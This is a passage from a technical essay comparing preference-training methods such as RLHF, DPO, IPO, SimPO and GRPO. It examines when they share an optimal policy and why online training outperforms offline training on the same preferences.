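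Those weights determine where training stops. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the policy comes to favor the chosen response, so training can settle at the labelers' 73% preference for A over B. In GRPO with groups of two, every pair with unequal rewards has the same weight however far the policy has moved, so training keeps favoring A, the majority's choice, until B almost disappears. Wu and colleagues found that groups of two retained 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16 with an eighth as many responses. That supports their view of GRPO as learning from contrasts, but neither the experiment nor the proof shows that GRPO and DPO have the same optimum.

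| Method | Preference assumption | Reference policy | Shared optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | Bradley-Terry | Yes | Yes |
| DPO and online DPO | Bradley-Terry | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-n | A reward that ranks responses | Yes, as the source of samples | Approximately |
| IPO | Win probabilities, with no Bradley-Terry assumption | Yes | No |
| KTO | Single labels and a prospect-theory value function | Yes | No |
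| SimPO | Bradley-Terry with a margin | No | No |
| ORPO | Logistic in the log-odds | No | No |
| GRPO with KL term | A reward from any source | Yes | No |
| GRPO without KL term | A reward from any source | No | No |

### An attempt to decide equivalence by algebra

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, tried to automate this kind of sorting with an algorithm called Opal. Opal starts from the margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. It treats each loss as a combination of three operations on the margin: adding a term for each response, multiplying by a weight, and applying a function such as the logistic. Opal can reduce a loss to a standard form if the added terms are differences between scores of individual responses, the weight depends only on the prompt, and the function always rises or always falls. Losses with the same standard form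 count as equivalent. If a loss fails any of these conditions, Opal produces a counterexample.

Gaikwad applied it to 33 methods. Twenty-five reduced to 14 standard forms, and ten of those 25, including DPO, shared one form. Five other methods, including GRPO and KTO, broke the rule about weights. For example, if a group contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, GRPO's normalized scores for them differ by 2.0. Adding two worse responses to the group reduces that difference to about 0.9, although the original pair is unchanged.

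The last three methods, including PPO-based RLHF, are outside Opal's scope because their losses don't compare pairs. Opal therefore can't detect the best-established equivalence in the field, between RLHF and DPO. Opal also rejects RLOO because RLOO's weights depend on the group, even though RLOO with a KL penalty has the same optimum as RLHF.

Gaikwad defines equivalence as giving the same preference order and the same best decisions. This is a much weaker condition than giving the same probabilities, although he also concludes that equivalent methods share an optimal policy. He groups Nash-MD with DPO, but their optimal policies can differ. Nash-MD aims for the equilibrium of a game in which policies compete to write the preferred response. In Vojnovic and Yun's formula for this equilibrium, each response's boost depends on its probability of winning, as in IPO, and not on its reward. In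 the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, the equilibrium gives the plan about 25% of the time, while DPO's optimum gives it 47% of the time. Both policies have the same preference order, favoring A over B and B over C relative to the reference, but a user would easily notice the difference in how often they give the plan.

Some of the other classifications are also doubtful. Opal gives SimPO and ORPO the same standard form, but ORPO's supervised loss on the chosen response isn't a function of the margin. Opal also classifies IPO as reducible, even though IPO's squared loss falls and then rises as the margin grows. Gaikwad's results help show which losses have similar parts, but they don't establish that ten methods would produce the same model.

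Methods that fit the same general formula can still have different optima. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) presents DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO as special cases of a general objective, which applies some function to the difference between two log-ratios. A logistic loss gives DPO and a squared loss gives IPO, but as we have seen, those have different optima.

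### Why methods outside the family might still agree

The shared-objective explanation predicts that RLHF, DPO and online DPO will produce similar models, and that best-of-n will produce a roughly similar one. It doesn't predict this for SimPO or for GRPO without a KL term, so if those methods produce much the same model as DPO, there must be another reason.

One candidate is that training stays near its starting point even without a penalty. Two models that have each moved only slightly from the same start can't be very different, whatever their objectives. And there is a simple case in which limited training has exactly the same effect as a KL penalty. Suppose that each training step maximizes the reward minus a cost for diverging from the *previous* step's policy, with coefficient $1/\eta$. By the derivation in the previous section, every step multiplies each response's probability by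 $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and rescales. After $T$ steps from the reference policy, the result is

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta T r(y)}$$

This is the shared optimum with $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$. Ten steps with $\eta = 0.1$ move the example's probabilities from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, although no term in the objective refers to the original policy. A small step size and an early stop have the same effect as a large $\beta$. The calculation also suggests that when many correct answers tie, their relative probabilities stay the same, because every step multiplies them by the same factor, and so training doesn't push the model toward an unreadable style.

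Real optimizers adjust billions of shared parameters, and their steps are not this simple. PPO and GRPO limit how far an update can usefully change a token's probability, and online training only reinforces responses that the model already produces. Both make large jumps less likely, but many small steps can still add up to a large change.

The evidence from actual training is mixed. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO models kept a low KL divergence from the starting model even though training did not penalize divergence. They credit a small learning rate, preference data that cover many domains and tasks, and language models' ability to learn new data without forgetting what they knew. Only the last of these depends on pretraining.

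Çağatan and Akgün used RLOO, an online algorithm, to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the KL penalty kept training stable. With the entropy bonus, the models soon overoptimized, raising their reward-model scores at the expense of summary quality.

Lowering the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ made training stable for the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The 1-billion model also beat its supervised starting point, and did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero. Nothing in the objective restrained the model at that setting, so the small learning rate appears to have been enough to prevent overoptimization. The 2.8-billion model still overoptimized at $10^{-7}$ and at half that rate. Each configuration was run only once, so the different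 result for the middle size could be chance.

SimPO is more stable than online training with an entropy bonus, even though their objectives are closely related. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed dataset and target margin partly replace the reference policy it lacks. Without a fixed dataset, a model can keep finding new responses that exploit the reward model.

Methods outside the family can still share faults with those inside it. Hu and colleagues study a broad class of losses that includes DPO and IPO, starting from a reference policy that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under mild assumptions about the data, that if minimizing such a loss improves the policy on the poor prompts, it also makes the policy worse on the ideal ones. DPO and IPO models could therefore lose some of the same good behaviour even though their optima differ.

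## The conditions under which a shared objective gives the same model

The ideal versions of RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy. Real training runs may still give different models, because real networks have limited capacity and learn from a limited number of labels from people who often disagree. The usual argument assumes that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the networks can represent the correct reward and policy, and that the data cover the kinds of response the trained model might give. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* adds that the reference policy must not favor rejected responses too strongly. The two methods can agree without Bradley-Terry preferences or such a reference policy, but limited capacity and poor coverage can make their results differ.

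### Labelers who disagree

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that DPO and RLHF can give the same policy even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the derivation of DPO assumes. DPO treats $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference as a reward, and it fits this implied reward with the same loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model. If the policy can take any form, finding the best policy under the DPO loss is the same as finding the best reward. Both methods therefore fit the same reward, and with the same $\beta$ they produce the same policy from it.

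This argument does not depend on how the labels were produced, whether by a crowd with conflicting tastes or by coin flips. It needs a best fit to exist, and Gölz and colleagues note that one exists if every response wins at least one comparison against every other.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of people. Everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, but the groups have different rewards for the same three responses. The last two columns below follow from those rewards if every pair of responses is equally common in the data.

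| Response | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Average reward | Comparisons won | Reward fitted to all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 54% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 51% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 45% | −0.13 |

No single Bradley-Terry model fits the combined labels. Response 1 beats response 3 in 57% of comparisons and response 2 beats response 3 in 52%, so under Bradley-Terry response 1 would have to beat response 2 about 55% of the time, but it wins slightly less than half the time. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a third of the time and $\beta = 1$. RLHF and DPO then give exactly the same probabilities for responses 1, 2 and 3, which are 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. The policy that maximizes the average person's reward minus the KL penalty gives 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. Both methods therefore rank response 1 above response 2, even though response 2 has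 the highest average reward.

The fitted rewards rank the responses in the same order as their shares of comparisons won. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this always happens when every pair is equally common. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to mixed labels then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. The Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that preference training therefore has the known faults of this rule. In the example, one of these faults is that response 2 comes second even though it narrowly beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

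The theorem covers anything that affects a label without being an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the few who need the grant. Since the data doesn't record who gave each label, DPO would teach the chatbot the same thing as RLHF.

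A Borda count also gives little weight to strong preferences. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones, and the rest slightly favor medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against each of the others, because a user can't choose a summary more than 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it. RLHF and DPO therefore both slightly favor medium summaries. The combined labels happen to fit a single Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the learned reward is right.

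When labelers disagree, the fit also depends on which pairs they see. Shirali and colleagues show that in the example with two groups, if responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% moves response 1 from second place to first. RLHF and DPO would both change their ranking this way if they used the same data. A developer who trains them on different mixtures of pairs could get different models, even with unlimited labels from the same people.

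Part of this problem is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues describe a population in which a small minority values one response highly and everyone else slightly prefers the alternatives. They choose the numbers so that every response wins exactly half its comparisons. If each person labels only one pair, no algorithm can tell which response has the highest average value. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. The distortion of RLHF and DPO with a KL limit can grow exponentially as people's choices become more sharply determined by their values. For Nash learning, the approach behind Nash-MD, it grows only linearly.

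In their bad case for RLHF and DPO, one popular response appears in most comparisons, but the reference policy almost never gives it. The reward model fits these comparisons well by fitting the rare comparison between the other two responses less well. The KL limit then forces the policy to choose between those two, where the reward is least accurate. RLHF and DPO make the same mistake, so their agreement would give a developer no reason to suspect it.

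### Networks that cannot represent the optimum

The argument so far lets the policy and the reward take any form. A real network can represent only some of these forms, and theorists call a target *realizable* if the network can represent it. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when one or both targets are not realizable. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and they score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

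They use an example with two good responses and a bad one that lies exactly halfway between them in the features available to the network. We can think of a formal letter, a chatty letter and an awkward mixture of the two. A limited policy has one adjustable setting, which runs from formal to chatty. Moving it either way makes one good letter more likely and the mixture less likely. A limited reward model has to give the mixture a reward halfway between those of the good letters. Suppose that the good letters have a true reward of 1 and the mixture 0, that the reference policy writes each a third of the time, and that $\beta = 0.1$. The scores are then:

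| Limited network | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward model only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With no limits, both methods reach the shared optimum, which writes each good letter about half the time.

With a limited policy, RLHF does better than DPO. Its reward model learns the true rewards, and the second stage finds the best policy available, which writes one of the good letters almost every time. DPO has no such stage. Labelers split evenly between the formal and chatty letters, which holds the setting in the middle, and their preferences for each of these letters over the mixture push the setting equally far in opposite directions. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy and writes the awkward mixture a third of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF always does at least as well as DPO in this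 situation, and that switching to online DPO may not help.

The result reverses when the reward model is limited. The same opposing forces now make it give all three letters equal rewards, so RLHF's second stage stays at the reference policy. DPO skips the reward model and reaches the optimum. More generally, DPO does at least as well as RLHF whenever only the reward model is limited.

If both networks are too weak, the result depends on how the set of implied rewards that the policy can represent compares with the set that the reward model can represent. When the two sets are the same, apart from constants that don't affect preferences, RLHF and DPO fit the same reward and get the same score. In the example, both return the reference policy. When one set is larger than the other, Shi and colleagues construct some cases in which RLHF does better and others in which DPO does better.

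Real policies have a limited number of parameters, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that the implied rewards of such a policy are only a subset of all possible rewards. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder than that of a reward model of equal size. The policy writes one token at a time, so the probability of each token has to reflect the value of everything that might follow it, while a reward model only has to score the finished response. But developers sometimes use a much smaller network for the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. It is therefore hard to predict which network will do better in a particular pair.

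Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with online DPO and RLHF on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better with a weak policy and DPO did better with a weak reward model. DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. In the strong-reward condition, RLHF used the true reward itself, so these tests are better evidence that capacity can matter than of how much it matters in ordinary training.

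Even with adequate networks, algorithms can take different paths to the optimum. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO approximately follows the RLHF objective if it samples its pairs in a particular way, but the approximation error can grow with the size of the rewards. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4 in their GPT-2 experiments, RLHF had a clear advantage at the largest multiplier.

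They also use weak reward models to explain why DPO outperformed PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment on film reviews. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO also did better when PPO was trained on the true reward.

### Learning from a limited number of labels

Two methods with the same optimum can need different amounts of data to get near it. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare them for rewards and policies that are built from fixed lists of features. Leaving aside the effect of the KL penalty itself, they find that $n$ labels give errors of about

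$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

where $d_R$ is the number of parameters in the reward and $d_P$ is the number in the policy. A small $\beta$ makes DPO's error larger, but a large one holds the policy back from the best reward. With the best compromise, DPO's error is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the reward has 100 parameters and the policy has 10,000, the error is then ten times as large for DPO as for RLHF.

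Nika and colleagues also consider the case where the reward model can't represent the true reward. This adds a constant error to RLHF that more labels won't remove, whereas DPO can reduce the extra error by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows. That fits the result above for weak reward models.

Shi and colleagues find that RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when the reward and the policy have the same number of parameters. In their example, a response consists of two tokens, and the part of the reward that comes from the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can therefore achieve an error of about $k \log d / n$, but DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, $d/n$ is about 14 times $k \log d / n$. DPO can't achieve the smaller error because the policy has to choose the first token before it writes the second. The probability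 of the first token therefore depends on the possible second tokens, so it can depend on all the features even when the reward depends on only a few.

Shi and colleagues prove an advantage over DPO only for a method that requires a lot of computation. To reach an error of $k \log d / n$, the method must restrict the reward to $k$ features and search for the best such set. They also analyze a method that needs less computation, but the error they can guarantee for it is larger, about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. Their lower limit for DPO applies when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that many labels the second method's guarantee is worse than $d/n$. In the example with 1,000 features and a million labels, the guarantee is 0.008 and $d/n$ is 0.001, ignoring constants. Ordinary RLHF uses neither method.

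Their experiments give some evidence about ordinary training. They trained GPT-2 Large models on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. As the number of comparisons fell, ordinary reward models learned both kinds of preference better than DPO's implied rewards did.

### Responses missing from the data

A preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of the responses a model could give. If labelers in the panicking-user example compare the plan (A) with the reassurance (B) but never see the brush-off (C), the DPO loss at $\beta = 1$ is lowest whenever A is 1.09 times as probable as B. The shared optimum, which gives A 47% of the time, B 43% and C 10%, meets this condition. A policy that gives A 1.04% of the time, B 0.96% and C 98% also meets it, so its DPO loss is the same.

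RLHF's reward model wasn't trained on C either, so its reward for C is unreliable. But the second stage samples responses from the policy and penalizes divergence from the reference. A policy that brushes the user off 98% of the time would incur a penalty of 1.09. RLHF would produce that policy only if the reward model gave C a reward of about 6, compared with 2 for A and 1 for B. The KL penalty therefore protects against moderate errors in the reward, but not against very large ones.

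This is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' proof that online and offline methods have the same optima no matter how narrow the data are. With labels only for A and B, there are many optima, one for each reward that C might have. RLHF and DPO share these optima, but an RLHF run and a DPO run can end at different ones, depending on how each network generalizes to C.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) states the requirement in terms of coverage. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the responses in the dataset come from. The data cover a policy $\pi$ if there is a limit $C$ such that, for every prompt and response,

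$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

The paper proves that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need *global* coverage, meaning the limit holds for every possible policy. For online reinforcement learning, it is enough that the limit holds for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because the KL penalty can keep the policy in that region.

Global coverage is an extremely strong requirement. For any response, some policy always gives it, so $\mu$ would have to give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. There are more than $10^{350}$ possible sequences of 75 tokens, so $C$ would have to be greater than $10^{350}$, which would make the guarantee worthless. Useful guarantees for DPO therefore need other assumptions. For example, *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes that the implied reward is bounded in order to extend its results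 to DPO.

Without such bounds, the implied reward can grow indefinitely, as it does for the unanimous pairs that IPO was designed to handle, which include every pair with only one label. When the gap in implied reward between the chosen and rejected responses reaches 5, the loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.007. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In practice, a network also learns from similar pairs, some of which will have the opposite label, and this limits the gap. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* cites a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues, who found that DPO's implied rewards tend towards infinity and can leave even the preferred responses with almost no probability.

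DPO can make a preferred response less likely because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. Suppose that DPO lowers the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.02 and that of B from 0.5 to 0.005, while C rises to 0.975. A has become ten times as likely relative to B, so at $\beta = 1$ the loss for preferring A to B falls from 0.69 to 0.10, even though the model now gives C, the brush-off, almost every time.

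*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the probability of preferred responses *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. The paper found catastrophic cases even when a model was trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses in held-out pairs were much lower after DPO, and attributes this partly to how similar the two responses in a pair often are.

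The shared optimum can make a preferred response less likely, as it does with B in the original example, so a fall in that response's probability under DPO doesn't by itself mean that DPO has missed the optimum. To tell whether it has, we have to look at which responses gain the lost probability.

Preference data can also leave out whole subjects. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models commonsense and mathematics tasks, then trained them on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their scores on the earlier tasks fell significantly after DPO or IPO. The paper's method kept those scores up by adding a penalty for diverging from the reference model on data outside the preference set. This suggests that comparing RLHF and DPO only on prompts like the training prompts could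 miss some differences between them.

### A reference policy that favors the rejected response

The title of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* refers to a condition on the reference policy. Write $\delta_\pi$ for the logarithm of the chosen response's probability divided by the rejected one's. The formula for the shared optimum then implies

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{r(y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\beta}$$

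If the reference favors the rejected response strongly enough, the reward difference can't offset the negative $\delta$, and the RLHF optimum still gives the rejected response more often than the chosen one. According to the paper, DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if this never happens in the data.

The three-response example is a counterexample. Most labelers prefer A to B, but the reference model gives A 20% of the time and B 50%, so $\delta$ is −0.92. At $\beta = 10$ the reward difference adds only 0.1, which is too little to satisfy the paper's condition. RLHF and DPO still have the same optimum, with the earlier probabilities of 0.22, 0.50 and 0.27, which favor B. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, but still claims that the two objectives differ.

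The error is in the step meant to separate them. The proof takes the RLHF optimum, shifts some probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it counts only the labels in which the chosen response wins. For A and B, suppose the shift doubles the gap in implied reward from 1 to 2. The loss on labels that favor A falls from 0.31 to 0.13, but 27% of labelers favor B, and the loss on their labels rises from 1.31 to 2.13. The average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.66, so the shift makes the policy worse.

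The proof doesn't depend on the reference favoring the rejected response. The same shift would lower the one-sided loss even with an excellent reference, which would contradict the other half of the theorem. In Shi and colleagues' analysis and in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, the loss for unlimited data includes labels in both directions, as Bradley-Terry preferences require.

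The separation in the proof comes from one-sided labels, which send DPO's implied reward to infinity. A reward model trained on those labels would have the same problem, because it minimizes the same loss. But the proof assumes that RLHF has the true, finite reward, while DPO has to learn from the one-sided labels.

The paper is still right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy continues to favor rejected responses. It also argues that DPO's updates weaken as the policy improves on the reference, and that this can make DPO slow to overcome a strong bias in the reference. For example, if the reference has a $\delta$ of −20 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on a pair starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 by the time the two responses are equally likely under the policy.

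The paper's alternative, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a margin that pushes the chosen response further ahead of the rejected one. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow explicit instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.0% after DPO and 35.1% after CPO. CPO is designed to reach a different policy from the shared optimum, so its higher score isn't evidence about whether DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

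## Why online training beats offline training on the same preferences

Online training uses responses that the model has just written, so they have to be scored. If the only human preferences available are those in a fixed dataset, the scores come from a reward model fitted to that dataset, and online training adds no information about what people want. Yet it tends to produce better models than offline training on the same preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the shared-objective explanation. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two kinds of training should do equally well under ideal conditions, then investigate why they don't in practice.

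### The equivalence theorem

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that a network can represent. Each policy implies a reward for a response, which is the log-probability the policy gives that response. Let $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ be the set of these implied rewards, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that the reward model can represent. The central assumption is that $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi)$, so the policy network and the reward model can express the same rewards.

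The simplest version of the theorem replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Offline training picks the policy $\hat\pi$ in $\Pi$ whose implied reward makes the labels most probable. The first stage of RLHF picks the reward $\hat r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ that makes the labels most probable. This is the same search over the same set, so $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The second stage of RLHF then maximizes

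$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi) = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The maximum is at $\pi = \hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that offline training found directly.

With a reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the theorem becomes

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

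where $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, summed over the dataset. This version also needs realizability. Out of all possible policies, the ones that fit the labels best, with and without the reference, must be in $\Pi$. Both versions assume that training finds the exact optimum, and neither depends on how many labels there are or which responses they cover.

### The same preferences, with and without new responses

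To compare online and offline training, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The offline runs applied DPO to about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online runs, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised fine-tuned model and adding one linear layer. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom summaries as a preference pair. Both sets of runs used the same loss, hyperparameters and number of training steps. They drew all the samples in one batch before training, so this is a mild form of online training.

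GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 600 posts with summaries written by people. The table gives the percentage of the model's summaries that GPT-4o preferred, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO | 56.1 | 60.8 |
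| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points at the smaller size and 5.9 at the larger. With 600 sampled posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so gaps this large at both sizes are unlikely to be chance. Extra training doesn't explain them, because a second epoch of offline DPO added only 2.5 points.

The experiment isn't an exact test of the theorem, though, because the online runs have different targets. The reward model always labels the higher-scoring summary as better. In the three-response example, labelers prefer the plan to the reassurance 73% of the time, but a reward model used this way would label the plan as better every time, and the DPO loss would then have no finite optimum. The runs that followed offline DPO with online DPO also switched the reference policy to the offline DPO model. Ideal training would then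 apply the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ twice, which is the same as halving $\beta$.

Some of the higher win rate could therefore come from moving further from the starting model, but this is probably not the whole explanation. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also scored the models without GPT-4o, using a measure that combines fit to the preference data with divergence from the reference model. Adding a round of online DPO to offline DPO improved this score too.

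### Five candidate explanations

Swamy and colleagues argue that online training gains no new information from the model's own responses. They rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information to it. Everything in the reward model came from the comparisons and the starting model, and offline DPO had both. Someone with unlimited computing power could even work out the best policy from the reward model without sampling anything. But a training run of limited length might still learn more from some examples than from others.

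Poor coverage of the policy's responses, discussed in the previous section, is another possible explanation for the gap between online and offline training. Swamy and colleagues accept that it contributes, but they note that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap in earlier work, and that SimPO does well without a reference policy. They also argue that their online and offline runs used the same regularizer. This last point is weak because, on the coverage explanation, the same regularizer works better when the data include the policy's own responses.

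Online training might also be an easier optimization problem. Redundant examples can make a solution easier to find, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. If so, adding more examples should help further. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This is evidence against the explanation, unless the first batch of samples had already provided most of the benefit.

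They also considered whether reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons include summaries from many different models, so they built a narrower dataset using only the starting model's summaries and had GPT-4o choose the winners. If variety explained the gap between online and offline training, the gap should shrink on this dataset. Offline DPO scored 56.8, online DPO 58.8, and offline followed by online DPO 65.2.

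Swamy and colleagues emphasize the last score, which is 8.4 points above offline DPO. But that model had an extra round of training and a different reference policy, and they report no comparable two-epoch offline run. When each method was run for one round from the same starting model, which is a closer comparison, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. They weren't surprised, because both methods were now learning from the same model's summaries with different labels. This suggests to me that much of the original advantage came from replacing other models' summaries with the starting model's own.

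Finally, reward models might generalize better than policies, and Swamy and colleagues confirm that they do. They compared three scoring methods built from the same network: a reward model, a policy's log-probabilities, and a DPO policy's log-ratios to the reference. On held-out human comparisons, their validation likelihoods at the smaller model size were 0.593, 0.567 and 0.526, and the order was the same at the larger size. The methods with higher likelihoods also picked better summaries in best-of-25 sampling. It is unclear why a network should score summaries more accurately through an added linear layer than through its own probabilities.

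### Judging a summary and writing one

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues favor is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. Writing is harder because, as noted earlier, the value of a token depends on everything that could follow it. With an entropy bonus, the value of adding token $a$ to a partial response $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,\,a} e^{r(y)}$$

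and the best policy picks $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Even when $r$ is simple, $Q$ can be complicated, because the sum covers every possible continuation. Getting from $r$ to $Q$ is the hard part, and reinforcement learning does that work in RLHF. DPO has to learn the equivalent of $Q$ directly from the labels.

This doesn't yet explain the gap, because classical statistics suggests that a reward model and a policy need the same amount of data if they can represent the same rewards. Swamy and colleagues add a second premise, that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The learned reward model then belongs to a set of simple rewards, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$, and reinforcement learning returns a policy that is optimal for one of them. In effect, RLHF searches only the small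 set of policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all of $\Pi$.

They prove that offline training restricted to the same small set would give the same result as RLHF, provided the network can represent every policy in the set. The only practical way they know to impose the restriction is to train a reward model first.

Judging summaries seems to need a smaller network than writing them. When Swamy and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a much smaller reward model chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Giving a 1.4-billion-parameter policy a larger reward model didn't help either.

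If the explanation is right, the gap should also disappear with unlimited labels, since enough data would determine the best policy directly. But when Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the dataset in the March 2025 version of their paper, the gap stayed roughly constant at 10 to 12 points. They infer that closing it on summarization would take far more labels than they had.

### Two tasks where the gap nearly disappears

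If the explanation is right, online training should have little advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In one task, the model wrote two-word summaries, so it had very little to plan. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs, the labels and the reference summaries. The win rate was 6.3% for the starting model, 21.9% after offline DPO and 23.2% after a further round of online DPO. The online round added 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for full-length summaries.

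The other task made judging harder. The reward was ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. The reward model wasn't given the human summary, so to judge perfectly it would have had to memorize the one for every post. A model that had memorized them could also write summaries with perfect scores by copying them. Offline DPO scored 0.354, adding online DPO gave 0.352, and a second epoch of offline DPO gave 0.358.

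Both results match the prediction, but other explanations could also account for them. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset can cover them better. And a reward model that isn't given the human summary probably predicts ROUGE-L poorly. If so, its labels wouldn't help, whatever causes the usual gap.

### Why policies make worse judges

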